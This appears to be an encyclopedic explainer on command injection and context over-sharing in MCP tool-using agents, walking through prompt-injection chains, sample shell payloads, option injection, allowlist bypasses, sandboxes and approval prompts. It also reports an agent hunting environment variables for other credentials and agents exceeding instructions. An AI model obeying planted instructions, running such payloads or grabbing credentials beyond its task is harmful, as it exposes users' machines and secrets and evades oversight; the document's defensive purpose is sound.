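# Command injection and context over-sharing in AI agents that use tools

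## How agents turn text into tool calls, and what a session holds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the model may call, such as one that runs a database query or looks up which program occupies a network port. Like a chatbot, an agent writes text for people to read, but it also writes text that other programs act on, and it keeps much of what it has read for later use. This can lead to command injection, where text that a stranger wrote runs as a command on somebody's computer. It can also lead to context over-sharing, where one user's information appears in another user's answers because the agent handled both users' information in the same stored conversation or memory. Context over-sharing can happen without an attacker.

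Many of the known cases involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Without such a standard, developers need a separate connector for each pairing of a model and a data source. The owner of a ticket system, for example, can write one MCP server, a program that offers tools, and any agent with an MCP client can discover and call those tools. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

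The Model Context Protocol's design document, *Architecture* (2026), describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or code editor, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. The host keeps the full conversation, while each server should receive only what it needs for its own job and should not see the other servers. The host therefore collects text from every source, and the model reads all of it together.

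### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to search a website's logs for yesterday's errors. Before the user types anything, the client requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs and their types. The host puts all this into the context, which is the text the model receives when it produces its next step. It then adds the earlier conversation and the user's new message.

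The model reads the context and produces a request to use a tool in place of an answer. For the log search, the core of the request might look like this:

```json
{ "name": "search_logs",
  "arguments": { "term": "error", "day": "2026-12-04" } }
```

The two values at the end are tool arguments. The model filled them in, and the user never typed a date. The Model Context Protocol's official specification page, *Tools* (2026), calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation.

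The host picks the request out of the model's output, and the client sends it to the server. The server's code, which is ordinary software, receives two strings. It might use them to open the log file itself, or to compose a database query or a line for the shell, the program that reads a line of text and runs it as operating-system commands. The client returns the result to the host, which adds it to the context. The model then either answers the user or requests another tool call, and it can use the result of one call to write the arguments of the next.

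The Model Context Protocol specification states that servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, an absolute requirement in technical standards, but nothing in the protocol checks whether they do. It only recommends, with "SHOULD", that clients show the inputs to the user before the call, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and check results before the model reads them. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), contained the same list, so developers had these instructions while many of the past year's flaws were live.

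The schema gives less protection than it seems to, because it can require that an argument be text but doesn't rule out hostile text. One of the specification's examples is a tool called `execute_sql`, whose `query` input is a string holding an entire database query. A query that deletes every record fits that schema. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes human approval as the main defence against agents' risky actions and often the only one. Approval works if the user reads the arguments and can recognise a stray piece of shell syntax in them, which most people who ask for a log search probably can't do.

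Untrusted input, meaning any text that someone other than the agent's operator or current user can influence, enters the path at several points:

- **Other people's content.** A web page, an email, a shared document or a support ticket arrives as a tool result. The user may have approved the call that fetched it, without having any idea what was in it.
- **Another server.** Tool descriptions go into the context as soon as the host connects. In NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the client into exposing the user's messages. The server presented a harmless description at installation and swapped it after its second use.
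- **Settings and addresses that the client handles itself.** A server may send the client a web address to open for login, and the model need not read it at all.

The user belongs on the list too when the agent serves the public. With a personal assistant, the user is also the owner, but anyone can write to a shop's support agent.

Text from any of these sources can reach a shell or a database if the model copies it into an argument and the server's code builds a command from that argument. The message doesn't record where the text came from, so the server can't distinguish a search term the user chose from one copied from a stranger's ticket.

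### Misleading the model and misleading the program

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction. According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, it is possible because the protocol does not separate instructions from data and the model cannot reliably tell them apart by itself. Anyone who controls some of the text the model reads may therefore be able to steer the agent without changing its code.

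Command injection happens at a later stage and affects a different component, the shell. The program behind the tool inserts a value into a command line, and the shell interprets part of that value as another command. (SQL injection is the same fault in a database query.) The shell exercises no judgement and handles the same string the same way every time.

Prompt injection can do serious damage on its own. Shen and colleagues describe an attack from early 2025 in which strangers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read such a file, the text in it caused the assistant to use a second tool to send out data from the developer's private repositories. Both tools worked as intended, and no program misread a value as a command.

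A server can also attack the client. CVE-2025-6514 was a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects local clients to remote servers. A malicious server could send it a crafted login address and thereby run commands on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that such attacks work because the client opens the address through a shell, which treats part of it as a command. The model plays no part in these attacks, or in those that bypass the agent. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page for security testers, explains that an MCP server is a web interface that accepts requests from any client able to send them, so an attacker can write the tool arguments by hand.

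Command injection can happen even when the model follows no hostile instruction. For example, a customer's support ticket might give the company name as `Northwind; echo INJECTED`, and the agent has to look up the company. The model correctly copies the exact name into the tool call. If the lookup tool pastes the name into a shell command, the shell also runs the part after the semicolon. An operator who tests only whether the model resists hostile instructions would miss this vulnerability.

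Prompt injection can let a stranger exploit a command injection flaw without an account on the machine. Command injection alone requires some way to get a chosen value to the vulnerable program, which may sit on a private machine with no connection to the outside. With prompt injection, the stranger writes a ticket or a web page, the agent reads it, the model composes the argument requested in the text, and the server's code runs it.

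Repairing either fault breaks that chain, but the repair on the program's side is far more dependable. Microsoft's *MCP05*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud, tells developers never to build shell commands by joining in user input. They should pass each value to the program separately, accept only values on a strict list, and avoid offering general command execution at all. The guide adds that inspecting input for suspicious patterns cannot reliably prevent command injection and should serve only as a supporting signal, although its closing summary begins by advising customers to route every request through Microsoft's own content filter. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* explains that such care is needed because users can influence what a model produces, so trusting its output is close to giving them indirect access to functions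 they should not control.

### What persists between turns

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. It can seem to remember because the surrounding software stores text and puts it back into the context. The software does this in several places, which have different owners and can fail in different ways.

A session is the stored conversation and state that an agent treats as one continuing exchange. The host keeps the conversation history and sends it to the model again at every step. The history includes tool results, so a customer record that the agent fetched on the second turn is still there on the twentieth. People in a group chat share one history by design, but the host can also cause this sharing by mistake if it stores two people's messages under the same session.

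Servers also keep state, such as a shopping cart, an open browser page or a half-finished database transaction. Until the protocol revision of 28 July 2026 removed session IDs, an MCP server could issue one for the client to send back with each later request. In the release note, the project's maintainers recommend that a server that needs state create a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a basket, and have the model pass it back as an ordinary tool argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

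But anyone who can read the context can also read the handles in it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes an attack in which a server creates a handle for one user, an attacker obtains or guesses it and calls the server with it, and the server operates on the first user's data without checking whose handle it is. The remedy is to store the state under a key that combines the user's identity with the handle, taking the identity from the verified login and never from anything the client supplies. Older servers need an equivalent check on their session IDs, because an ID identifies the session but doesn't prove who sent the request.

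A session can also leak data through an ordinary bug, without any attack. Microsoft's *MCP10* describes a hypothetical server shared by several customer organisations, or tenants. A salesperson at Company A asks for a summary of pending deals, and a flaw in session handling attaches the result to Company B's session ID. Later, an employee of Company B asks about something unrelated and receives Company A's customer names and prices. Microsoft recommends storing context under keys that combine tenant, user and session, and separating tenants again in the database. It also notes that Azure has no built-in way to tell whom a piece of data belongs to. Filtering outputs for personal details might catch some leaks, but not a price list, which contains none.

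Long-term memory outlasts the session. An agent writes notes about a user's preferences or past tasks to a store, and software retrieves the relevant ones in later conversations. A team may want a shared store so that the agent can tell one colleague what another decided. Notes are shared by accident when the search for relevant ones doesn't filter by owner. Gaire and colleagues also warn that malicious text can persist in shared files and contaminate later sessions or other agents. A single poisoned document can therefore keep influencing an agent long after it was opened.

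Caches are the least conspicuous of these stores. They keep copies of earlier responses to save repeated requests. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires a server to label certain results, such as its list of tools or the contents of a resource, as "public" or "private". Any gateway may serve a public result to any user, while a private one must stay with the login that produced it. This relies on the server's author choosing the right label. If a server tailors its tool list to each user's permissions but marks the list public, a gateway can follow the rules and still give one user's list to another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit defaults to private, so an author using it would have to mark the list public explicitly. The caching rules don't cover the results of ordinary tool calls, though a developer can add a separate cache for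 them.

### The two OWASP entries

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of web security risks, has a top-ten list for MCP that includes both command injection and context over-sharing. It defines MCP05, "Command Injection & Execution", as an agent that "constructs and executes system commands, shell scripts, API calls, or code snippets" from untrusted input without proper validation or sanitisation. The input may come from user prompts, retrieved context or third-party data. The definition is broad enough to include SQL injection, but it is a little misleading, since often the agent only fills in a value and the server's code constructs the command. OWASP lists prompt injection separately, as MCP06, where the model itself is the interpreter that the hostile text exploits. Its 2026 list for language-model applications makes a similar division, with prompt injection ranked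 first and improper output handling last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

MCP10, "Context Injection & Over-Sharing", describes context as working memory that holds prompts, retrieved data and intermediate outputs across agents or sessions. When contexts are "shared, persistent, or insufficiently scoped", sensitive information from one task, user or agent may become visible to another. The short definition covers only leakage, despite the word "injection" in the title. It omits the case where one user plants text that changes what the agent does for another.

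Both entries are provisional. The list's numbering uses the year 2025, but in late November 2026 the OWASP project was still in its third phase, beta release and pilot testing, and the final release had not come out. The categories are useful as shared vocabulary, but their wording may change.

In May, two months before MCP dropped its session IDs, the National Security Agency observed that the protocol did not define how to tie a session to an identity and left this to whoever built the system. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July revision as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, but the NSA's account suggests that they already had many of those duties. A server's author can keep values out of command lines and check who owns a handle. The host's maker decides which conversations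 share a context, and the operator decides what the server's process can access if other protections fail. In a real incident, several of these people could have prevented the harm, and each may have assumed that another would. A review of any incident should therefore identify which boundary was missing and who should have enforced it.

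## A port-lookup tool that pasted its input into a shell command

In September 2025 the security researcher Liran Tal disclosed a command injection flaw in `create-mcp-server-stdio`, a template for writing MCP servers. The template includes a sample tool, `which-app-on-port`, that finds which program is using a network port, a numbered point at which a program accepts connections. Developers often need this lookup because a second program usually can't start on a port already in use. OSV's *@akoskm/create-mcp-server-stdio is vulnerable to MCP Server Command Injection through `exec` API* (2025), a public copy of advisory GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 0.0.13 as the fixed version.

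### From the model's argument to the shell

Suppose a developer's web server won't start, and the developer asks the agent what is using port 3000. The model fills in the tool's only argument:

```json
{ "name": "which-app-on-port", "arguments": { "port": 3000 } }
```

The template runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside the browser. When the call arrives, the tool's code builds a command line and runs it:

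```js
exec(`lsof -t -i tcp:${port}`, ...)
```

JavaScript replaces `${port}` with the value, so the line becomes `lsof -t -i tcp:3000`. The program `lsof` lists open files and connections, and these options limit its output to the ID numbers of the processes using that port. Node.js' *Child process* explains that `exec` starts a shell and gives it the whole string. The shell splits the line at the spaces and runs `lsof` with three arguments. If the output is 4127, the code inserts it into a second command, `ps -p 4127 -o comm=`, to look up that process's name. The model can then tell the developer that, for instance, an old copy of the web server is still running.

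Now suppose the argument is the text `3000; echo INJECTED`. The same code produces this line:

```sh
lsof -t -i tcp:3000; echo INJECTED
```

A semicolon outside quotation marks ends one shell command and begins the next. The shell therefore runs `lsof -t -i tcp:3000`, which prints 4127, and then `echo INJECTED`, which prints INJECTED. The shell receives a single string, and nothing in it marks the first fifteen characters as the tool developer's and the rest as the model's. `echo` is harmless, but an attacker could replace it with any program the server's account may run. A server built from this template normally runs on the user's own machine, so the account is probably the user's.

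The tool's code then treats the combined output, 4127 followed by INJECTED on a new line, as a process ID and pastes it into the second command. A line break also ends a command, so the shell runs `ps -p 4127` and then searches for a program called INJECTED. It finds none and returns an error. The developer sees a failed lookup, although the injected command has already run.

The second command is a separate injection point because its input comes from the first command's output. It can also fail without an attacker. When two processes use the same port, `lsof` prints two numbers on separate lines, and the shell tries to run the second number as a program.

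### Could the text have reached the command?

The tool's schema declares the port as a number, but `3000; echo INJECTED` is text. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official TypeScript kit for MCP servers uses a single schema to describe the argument to the model and to check each call before the tool's code runs. That documentation covers the current version of the kit, while the template used a function from the previous version.

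In Node.js Security's *Command Injection Vulnerability in Create MCP Server STDIO Tool Exposes System Monitoring*, Tal writes that an attack needs a way to bypass the validation or a step that converts the value. Neither the advisory nor the write-up includes a call that gets text past the schema. A genuine number can't carry an injection, because JavaScript prints it without any characters that are special to the shell. The score of 9.3 is for a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network, without an account or any action by the user. That score looks too high for this tool as its author declared it.

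The line of code is still dangerous because its safety depends entirely on a check elsewhere. The template is meant to be copied, and a developer who reuses the line for a hostname or file name will declare the argument as text. The schema will then accept a semicolon.

If a tool does accept text, an attacker can supply the command through prompt injection. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107* documents a test on `git-mcp-server`, a server that lets agents use the version-control program Git. The tester asked the agent for a project's history, which contained hidden instructions. The model followed them and requested a call to another tool, with a shell command in one of the arguments. The tester had to approve that call manually unless the client's auto-run mode was on, in which case the command ran without review.

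### Repairing it in steps

The repair that matters most is to take the shell out. Node.js has a second function, `execFile`, that accepts the program's name and a list of arguments:

```js
execFile("lsof", ["-t", "-i", `tcp:${port}`], ...)
```

In Python, the equivalent is `subprocess.run` with a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["lsof", "-t", "-i", f"tcp:{port}"], capture_output=True)
```

The operating system starts `lsof` directly and gives it each list item as one argument. With the hostile value, the last argument is the whole text `tcp:3000; echo INJECTED`. `lsof` can't interpret that as a port, so it prints an error and exits. No second command runs, because no shell ever looks for a semicolon. The guide *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* compares this with a parameterised database query, in which the values travel separately from the query. The template's author made this change,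 replacing `exec` with `execFile`, as the lines of the patch in SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54994* show. (The number is the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities.)

`execFile` has a `shell` option, off by default, that can undo this protection by running the command through a shell. Python's `subprocess` has the same option, `shell=True`. Developers turn it on for convenience, because without a shell they lose features such as pipes and filename wildcards.

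Windows adds an exception for batch files (`.bat` or `.cmd`), which need the Windows command shell to run. Node.js can't launch them through `execFile`. Python can, but Windows may then start a shell implicitly and expose the arguments to it. In *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*, the contributor zooba reported that Python's security team had found no way to detect this case without causing new problems. The maintainers changed the documentation instead. In CPython's *Clarify implicit launching of shells by subprocess*, they replaced the promise that Python would "never implicitly call a system shell" with the weaker promise that the library won't "implicitly choose" to call one.

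The next step is to accept only a real port number. Ports go up to 65535, and programs don't listen on port 0, so the code can refuse everything except a whole number from 1 to 65535:

```js
if (!Number.isInteger(port) || port < 1 || port > 65535) {
  throw new Error("port must be a whole number from 1 to 65535");
}
```

This rejects `3000; echo INJECTED` before any program starts, along with mistakes such as 70000 or 3000.5. It would have prevented the injection even with `exec` still in place. But the check must apply to the value that the command will use. JavaScript's `parseInt` turns `3000; echo INJECTED` into 3000 by ignoring everything after the digits, so code that checks the result of `parseInt` but pastes the original text into the command is still vulnerable.

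Tal's repaired version also checks that the output of `lsof` contains only digits before passing it to `ps`. This blocks the second injection path, but the tool then returns an error for any port that two processes share. A better version would split the output into lines and check each one.

The same limit belongs in the schema, which in the TypeScript kit looks like this:

```js
port: z.number().int().min(1).max(65535)
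```

This helps mainly in ordinary use. The model receives the limits before it writes the argument, and if the value is still wrong, it gets an explanation and can try again. In the kit's documentation, a search tool with a maximum of 50 results rejects a request for 999 and returns a message that includes the limit. The Model Context Protocol specification classifies such rejections as tool results, which clients should show to the model so that it can correct itself.

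The server has to enforce the limit too, because an attacker may write the request by hand. In the TypeScript kit, one schema both declares the limit and enforces it, so the explicit test in the tool's code repeats an earlier check. The test adds three lines, and it still works if someone later loosens the schema or calls the function from elsewhere in the program.

Passing arguments as a list works for any value, including company names and search terms, for which no narrow rule exists. The range check needs a value with a known form, but it also keeps invalid input away from `lsof`. None of the three steps prevents a misled model from looking up port 22 when the user wanted port 3000, because 22 is a valid port. Only limiting who may use the tool, or which ports it reports, would help with that.

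### Why removing characters is weaker

Deleting dangerous characters from the value before passing it to `exec` works only if the developer knows which characters are dangerous. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in `mcp-package-docs`, a server that gives agents documentation for programming packages. The server pasted unchecked input into `exec`, as the port tool did. The record gives `|`, `>` and `&&` as examples of characters an attacker could use, but a filter that removed only those would leave `3000; echo INJECTED` unchanged.

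MITRE's *CVE-2026-25546* (2026) gives a single `&` and `$(command)` as other examples. The record concerns `godot-mcp`, which lets agents work with the Godot game engine. A Unix shell runs the command inside `$(...)` and inserts its output into the line, even if the value is wrapped in double quotation marks.

The set of special characters also depends on the shell, as the Node.js documentation notes. A semicolon, for example, separates commands in a Unix shell but not in the standard Windows one. Escaping, which marks special characters so that the shell treats them as plain text, therefore depends on the shell too. Farris pointed out in *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS* that Python's escaping function, `shlex.quote`, works only on Unix and that the documentation omitted this.

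Even a complete filter can fail if it removes characters in the wrong order. If it removes `&&` first and `|` second, it turns `&|&` into `&&`. Filtering also damages legitimate input. A customer called "Smith & Sons" becomes "Smith  Sons", and the lookup fails or returns the wrong customer. The range check avoids these problems because its author needs to know only what a port number looks like, and passing arguments as a list leaves the customer's name intact.

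The two flaws also show how easily the port tool's mistake recurs. In `godot-mcp`, one shared function passed the game project's path to `exec`, so every tool that accepted a project path had the flaw, including those for creating a scene and loading an image. Fixing that function could protect all of them, and version 0.1.1 contains a patch. The maintainers of `mcp-package-docs` fixed their server in version 0.1.27, though the recommended version in the record is 0.1.28. The pattern is common enough that researchers have scanned tens of thousands of tool servers for injection flaws.

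### What a list of arguments does not stop

A program started without a shell still interprets its own arguments, and most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. If a tool lets the model fill in a whole argument, a hostile value can be an option that changes what the program does, where the developer expected a name. This is option injection, which many advisories call argument injection.

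*Use subprocess securely*, a guide for developers of the OpenStack cloud software, unintentionally shows that input can still be unsafe without a shell. It includes a Python function that joins a server's name to a `ping` command, so a semicolon in the name starts a second command. The function it marks as correct removes the shell by passing `ping`, `-c`, `1` and the server's name as a list. But if the name is `-V`, the usual Linux version of `ping` prints its version number and contacts no server. The consequences are likely to be small with `ping`, but *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* warns that the file-search program `find` has options for reading and writing arbitrary files, so unchecked input to it can let an attacker take control of the machine even without a shell.

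The best-documented case in an MCP server is in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's reference server for Git. Its `git_diff` tool compares the current files with another version, which the model names in an argument called `target`. The value should be a Git reference, such as the branch name `main`, but the server passed it to Git as a separate argument without checking its form. If the target was `--stat`, Git treated it as an option and returned a table of how many lines changed in each file. That result is harmless, but Git also has an option that writes the output to a file of the caller's choice.

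GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that an attacker could overwrite files on the machine. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, adds in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that the comparison is usually empty, so the target file loses its contents. A stranger could supply the value through prompt injection.

Cyata's first report to Anthropic, on 24 June 2025, concerned other weaknesses in the same server, and Anthropic closed it a day later as informative. Cyata reported the option injection in `git_diff` on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the report later that month, accepted it in September and committed a short fix on 17 December. The server now refuses any value that begins with a hyphen, which blocks options, and then uses Git to check that the value refers to a real version in the repository. The repository's existing references therefore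 serve as the allow-list.

Refusing a leading hyphen is much more reliable than filtering out shell characters, because it depends on a single rule of a single program and because the server rejects the value instead of trying to clean it. Git doesn't allow branch names that begin with a hyphen anyway, so users lose nothing.

The advisory on the port tool recommends a more general remedy, putting `--` before the value, because many programs treat everything after that marker as plain data. This would not have worked in `git_diff`, because Git uses `--` to separate versions from file names, so `git diff -- main` looks for changes in a file called `main`. A developer has to know how each program reads its arguments. The port tool doesn't need the marker because its code puts `tcp:` before the value, so the argument can never start with a hyphen.

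OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026), published on 4 September, describes nearly the same flaw as the one Anthropic fixed. It affects three tools in the server from the Fluid Attacks test, which show a project's history, differences and individual versions. None of them checked for a leading hyphen, so an attacker could write files outside the repository. The record lists 2.15.3 as the last affected version and does not list a repaired one. An operator still running an affected version can withhold the three tools from the agent, or run the server in a sandbox that lets it write only to the repository.

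## mcp-shell, a tool built to run commands

The port-lookup tool ran only one program, so its author could keep the value separate from the command and check that it was a port number. `mcp-shell`, an MCP server written in Go, has a `shell_exec` tool that takes a string from the model and runs the whole string as a command on the machine. For example, the model sends `ls` when a user asks what is in a folder. If a web page misleads the model into sending `echo INJECTED`, that is also an ordinary command, and no check on the string can reveal that the user never wanted it.

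Developers still want tools like this because an agent that writes software has to compile, test, search and install things that nobody could list in advance. The operator can only control which programs may start, what they can reach and who must approve them first.

### Two faults in the checks

Before version 0.6.0, `mcp-shell` had a "secure mode" with checks that looked sensible. The server split the command at the spaces, looked up the first word in a list of permitted programs, and refused most shell special characters. It then started the program directly, with the other words as a list of arguments, which is the fix that worked for the port tool.

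These checks were off unless the operator supplied a configuration file. Without the file, the server allowed every command, according to *CVE-2026-55580 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The project's installation steps and sample client settings both left the file out, so anyone who followed them got a working server and had little reason to look further. An older copy of the project's documentation, *MCP Shell*, stated that security was off by default and described this as fine for local development. But a developer's machine usually holds the private code and login keys that an attacker would want.

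Other operators used the project's Docker image, a ready-made package that runs the server in a container, apart from most of the machine. The image had the checks switched on, but its list of permitted programs included bash and Python, which are interpreters, meaning programs that read text and carry it out as instructions. If the first word of a command is `bash`, the lookup succeeds. The author had removed the shell between the server and the program, but bash is itself a shell and can run whatever command the remaining words contain. Filtering out special characters doesn't help, because `echo INJECTED` has none. Python can likewise run a script that the agent saved to disk one step earlier.

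Kodem's *CVE-2026-55580* reproduces text by the person who reported both faults, who pointed out that together they affected people who skipped the security settings and people who trusted them. GitHub rated the severity 8.6 out of 10, lower than the port tool's 9.3, because it assumed that the attack starts on the same machine. In practice this flaw looks easier to exploit, since a misled model only has to write a command.

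Version 0.6.0 turned the checks on by default, with a short list of permitted programs. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55580*, operators must now set a switch with "unsafe" in its name to remove all restrictions, and the server warns them at start-up if their list contains a shell interpreter. Safe defaults take little effort, although people who relied on the unrestricted version have to change their settings. They don't protect people who turn the checks off on purpose, which is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

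### Which programs a list can permit

A program is safe to permit only if none of its options or inputs lets it start another program. Bash and Python fail this test, and so do many programs with a narrower purpose.

Git lets users define abbreviations for commands, including shell commands, and it accepts these definitions as a command-line option. OSV's *CVE-2026-55582* (2026) describes how `mcp-shell` permitted Git without checking its options, and how its filter for special characters omitted the one needed for this attack. The maintainers added the character in 0.6.0 and, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55582* reports, also removed Git from the default list. Removing Git was the more dependable change, because Git has hundreds of options and others may also start programs. The search program `find` can also start another program for each file it finds, yet the older documentation included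 it in a sample list for secure mode.

A program's inputs include the files it reads. The build program `make` runs the commands in a project file called a Makefile, so permitting `make` permits any command the Makefile contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and recompiles the project. With a different Makefile, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

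A program that passes the test can still do harm. `cat` doesn't start other programs, but it will print a private key if the account can read the key file. A program that only writes files might change a settings file that a shell later runs. The list therefore has to be combined with a limit on which files the permitted programs can reach.

Users tend to write much looser lists than this. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for permitted shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. Claude Code now ignores such rules while its automatic checking is on.

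### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox restricts commands without having to predict what they will do. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's command sandbox, describes two limits. The operating system lets commands write only inside the project folder, and a proxy passes their network traffic only to approved sites. A hostile command could send out the user's keys if it had open network access, and it could alter the system to regain that access if it could write outside the folder. Every program a command starts inherits both limits, so they apply whether the command goes through bash, Python or Git.

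Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer unless the user denies access to particular folders, and approving a broad site such as github.com lets them send out what they read. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. The sandbox also covers only Claude Code's own command tool. Anthropic warns that MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine, so someone who adds `mcp-shell` has to sandbox that server separately or sandbox the whole agent.

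Some products have no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found in July that OpenAI's Codex had the most thorough sandbox, Claude Code's was optional, and Mistral Vibe had none.

In May, the reporter of the `mcp-shell` faults objected to relying on a sandbox instead of repairing them. People who had followed the installation steps wouldn't know they needed a sandbox, and a hostile command inside it could still use any files, secrets and network access the operator had put there. That is a good argument for safe defaults. The second point also applies to a repaired general-purpose tool, so an operator should put into the sandbox only what they would let a misled agent read, change or lose.

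Sandboxes add little delay. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one for Linux that adds about 5 milliseconds when a program starts. The larger drawback is that some work fails. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, three times each, with full rights and then under strict limits. The limits required agents to use an ordinary account, write to only a few folders and reach only approved sites. Under them, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade.

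The loss in ordinary work may well be smaller. The benchmark's tasks were designed for agents with free use of the machine. The agents weren't told about the limits and discovered them through errors, and many runs ended in a timeout or a wrong solution. In ordinary work, an operator can at least tell the agent what it may not do.

Switching to an ordinary account can cause much of the loss by itself. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of tasks with administrator rights and 56.6% with an ordinary account. Adding the file and network limits lowered this only to 53.9%. An ordinary account prevents a command from replacing system programs, but it doesn't protect the developer's own files if the agent runs under the developer's account. A separate account, like the one in the `mcp-shell` Docker image, gives more protection.

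Programs often receive passwords and access tokens through environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes on to every program it starts. Agents can misuse these secrets even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens. The current `mcp-shell` passes only three variables to the commands it runs, for the program search path, the home folder and the language. This doesn't hide keys stored in files, so the sandbox has to protect those.

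Taking secrets away also breaks the commands that need them. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that keeps the real Git credential outside the sandbox. The proxy attaches the credential only after checking which branch the agent is trying to update. The agent can't leak the credential, but it can still send bad code to the permitted branch, and each service needs a similar proxy.

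### Asking a person

Unlike a sandbox, a person can judge whether a command fits what they asked for. But approving commands takes time and attention, and most products prompt for approval often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that prompt for approval and found that most do so for individual commands or calls.

Anthropic's August report describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

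Anthropic was making the automatic check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful on their own machines. Still, real users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, and the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

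In an earlier test by Anthropic, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Neither a person nor a model can tell whether `make clean && make` is safe from its text alone. Wu and colleagues therefore built a system that saves a copy of a container's state before running each command there without network access. A second model receives a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If that model rejects the command, the system restores the saved state. Harm occurred in 7.8% of 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden in a project's own tools, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. The new system wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. It can't reverse anything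 outside the container, so it helps less with commands that send an email or change a live database.

Those irreversible commands are the ones a person should review. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with an approval setting that lets the agent read logs and edit the user's project files without asking, but requires it to ask before writing elsewhere in the home folder or submitting a job. A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts, by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, and people may then read the remaining ones more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they probably rejected some of those plans because they were poor, not dangerous.

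### Replacing the shell with narrow tools

The maintainers of `mcp-shell` have since stopped checking command strings. In the current version of *MCP Shell*, the server offers separate tools by default for jobs such as reading a file, searching text and viewing Git history, and it builds each command itself. The `shell_exec` tool is available only when the "unsafe" switch is on, and no checks apply to it.

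Suppose a developer wants an agent to run a project's tests. With `shell_exec`, the model writes `go test ./...`, but a misled model could write anything else. In the new version, the operator can put that command in the configuration file:

```yaml
scripts:
  test: ["go", "test", "./..."]
```

The model then supplies only the script's name:

```json
{ "name": "run_script", "arguments": { "name": "test" } }
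```

If the model sends `echo INJECTED` as the name, no script matches and nothing runs. The operator can review the one fixed command in advance, and the developer no longer has to approve it each time.

The agent loses flexibility. A developer fixing one failing test may want the agent to run only that test or ask for more detailed output, but the agent can't do either until the operator adds another entry. It also can't download a missing package or send its finished work to a shared repository, because the server has no network tools.

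The fixed command is still risky because `go test` compiles and runs the project's test files. If the agent can edit those files, or a stranger contributed some of them, the tests can do anything the account is allowed to do, so the operator still needs to sandbox them. The narrow tools for reading and searching are a clearer improvement, because the server rejects any path outside one folder and the agent doesn't need a shell.

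## Server launch settings that run as commands

The configuration file for `mcp-shell` lists the commands that the server may run. An MCP client's settings file can specify the command that starts the server. Anyone who can change that entry can run a program on the machine without misleading a model or hiding a semicolon in a value.

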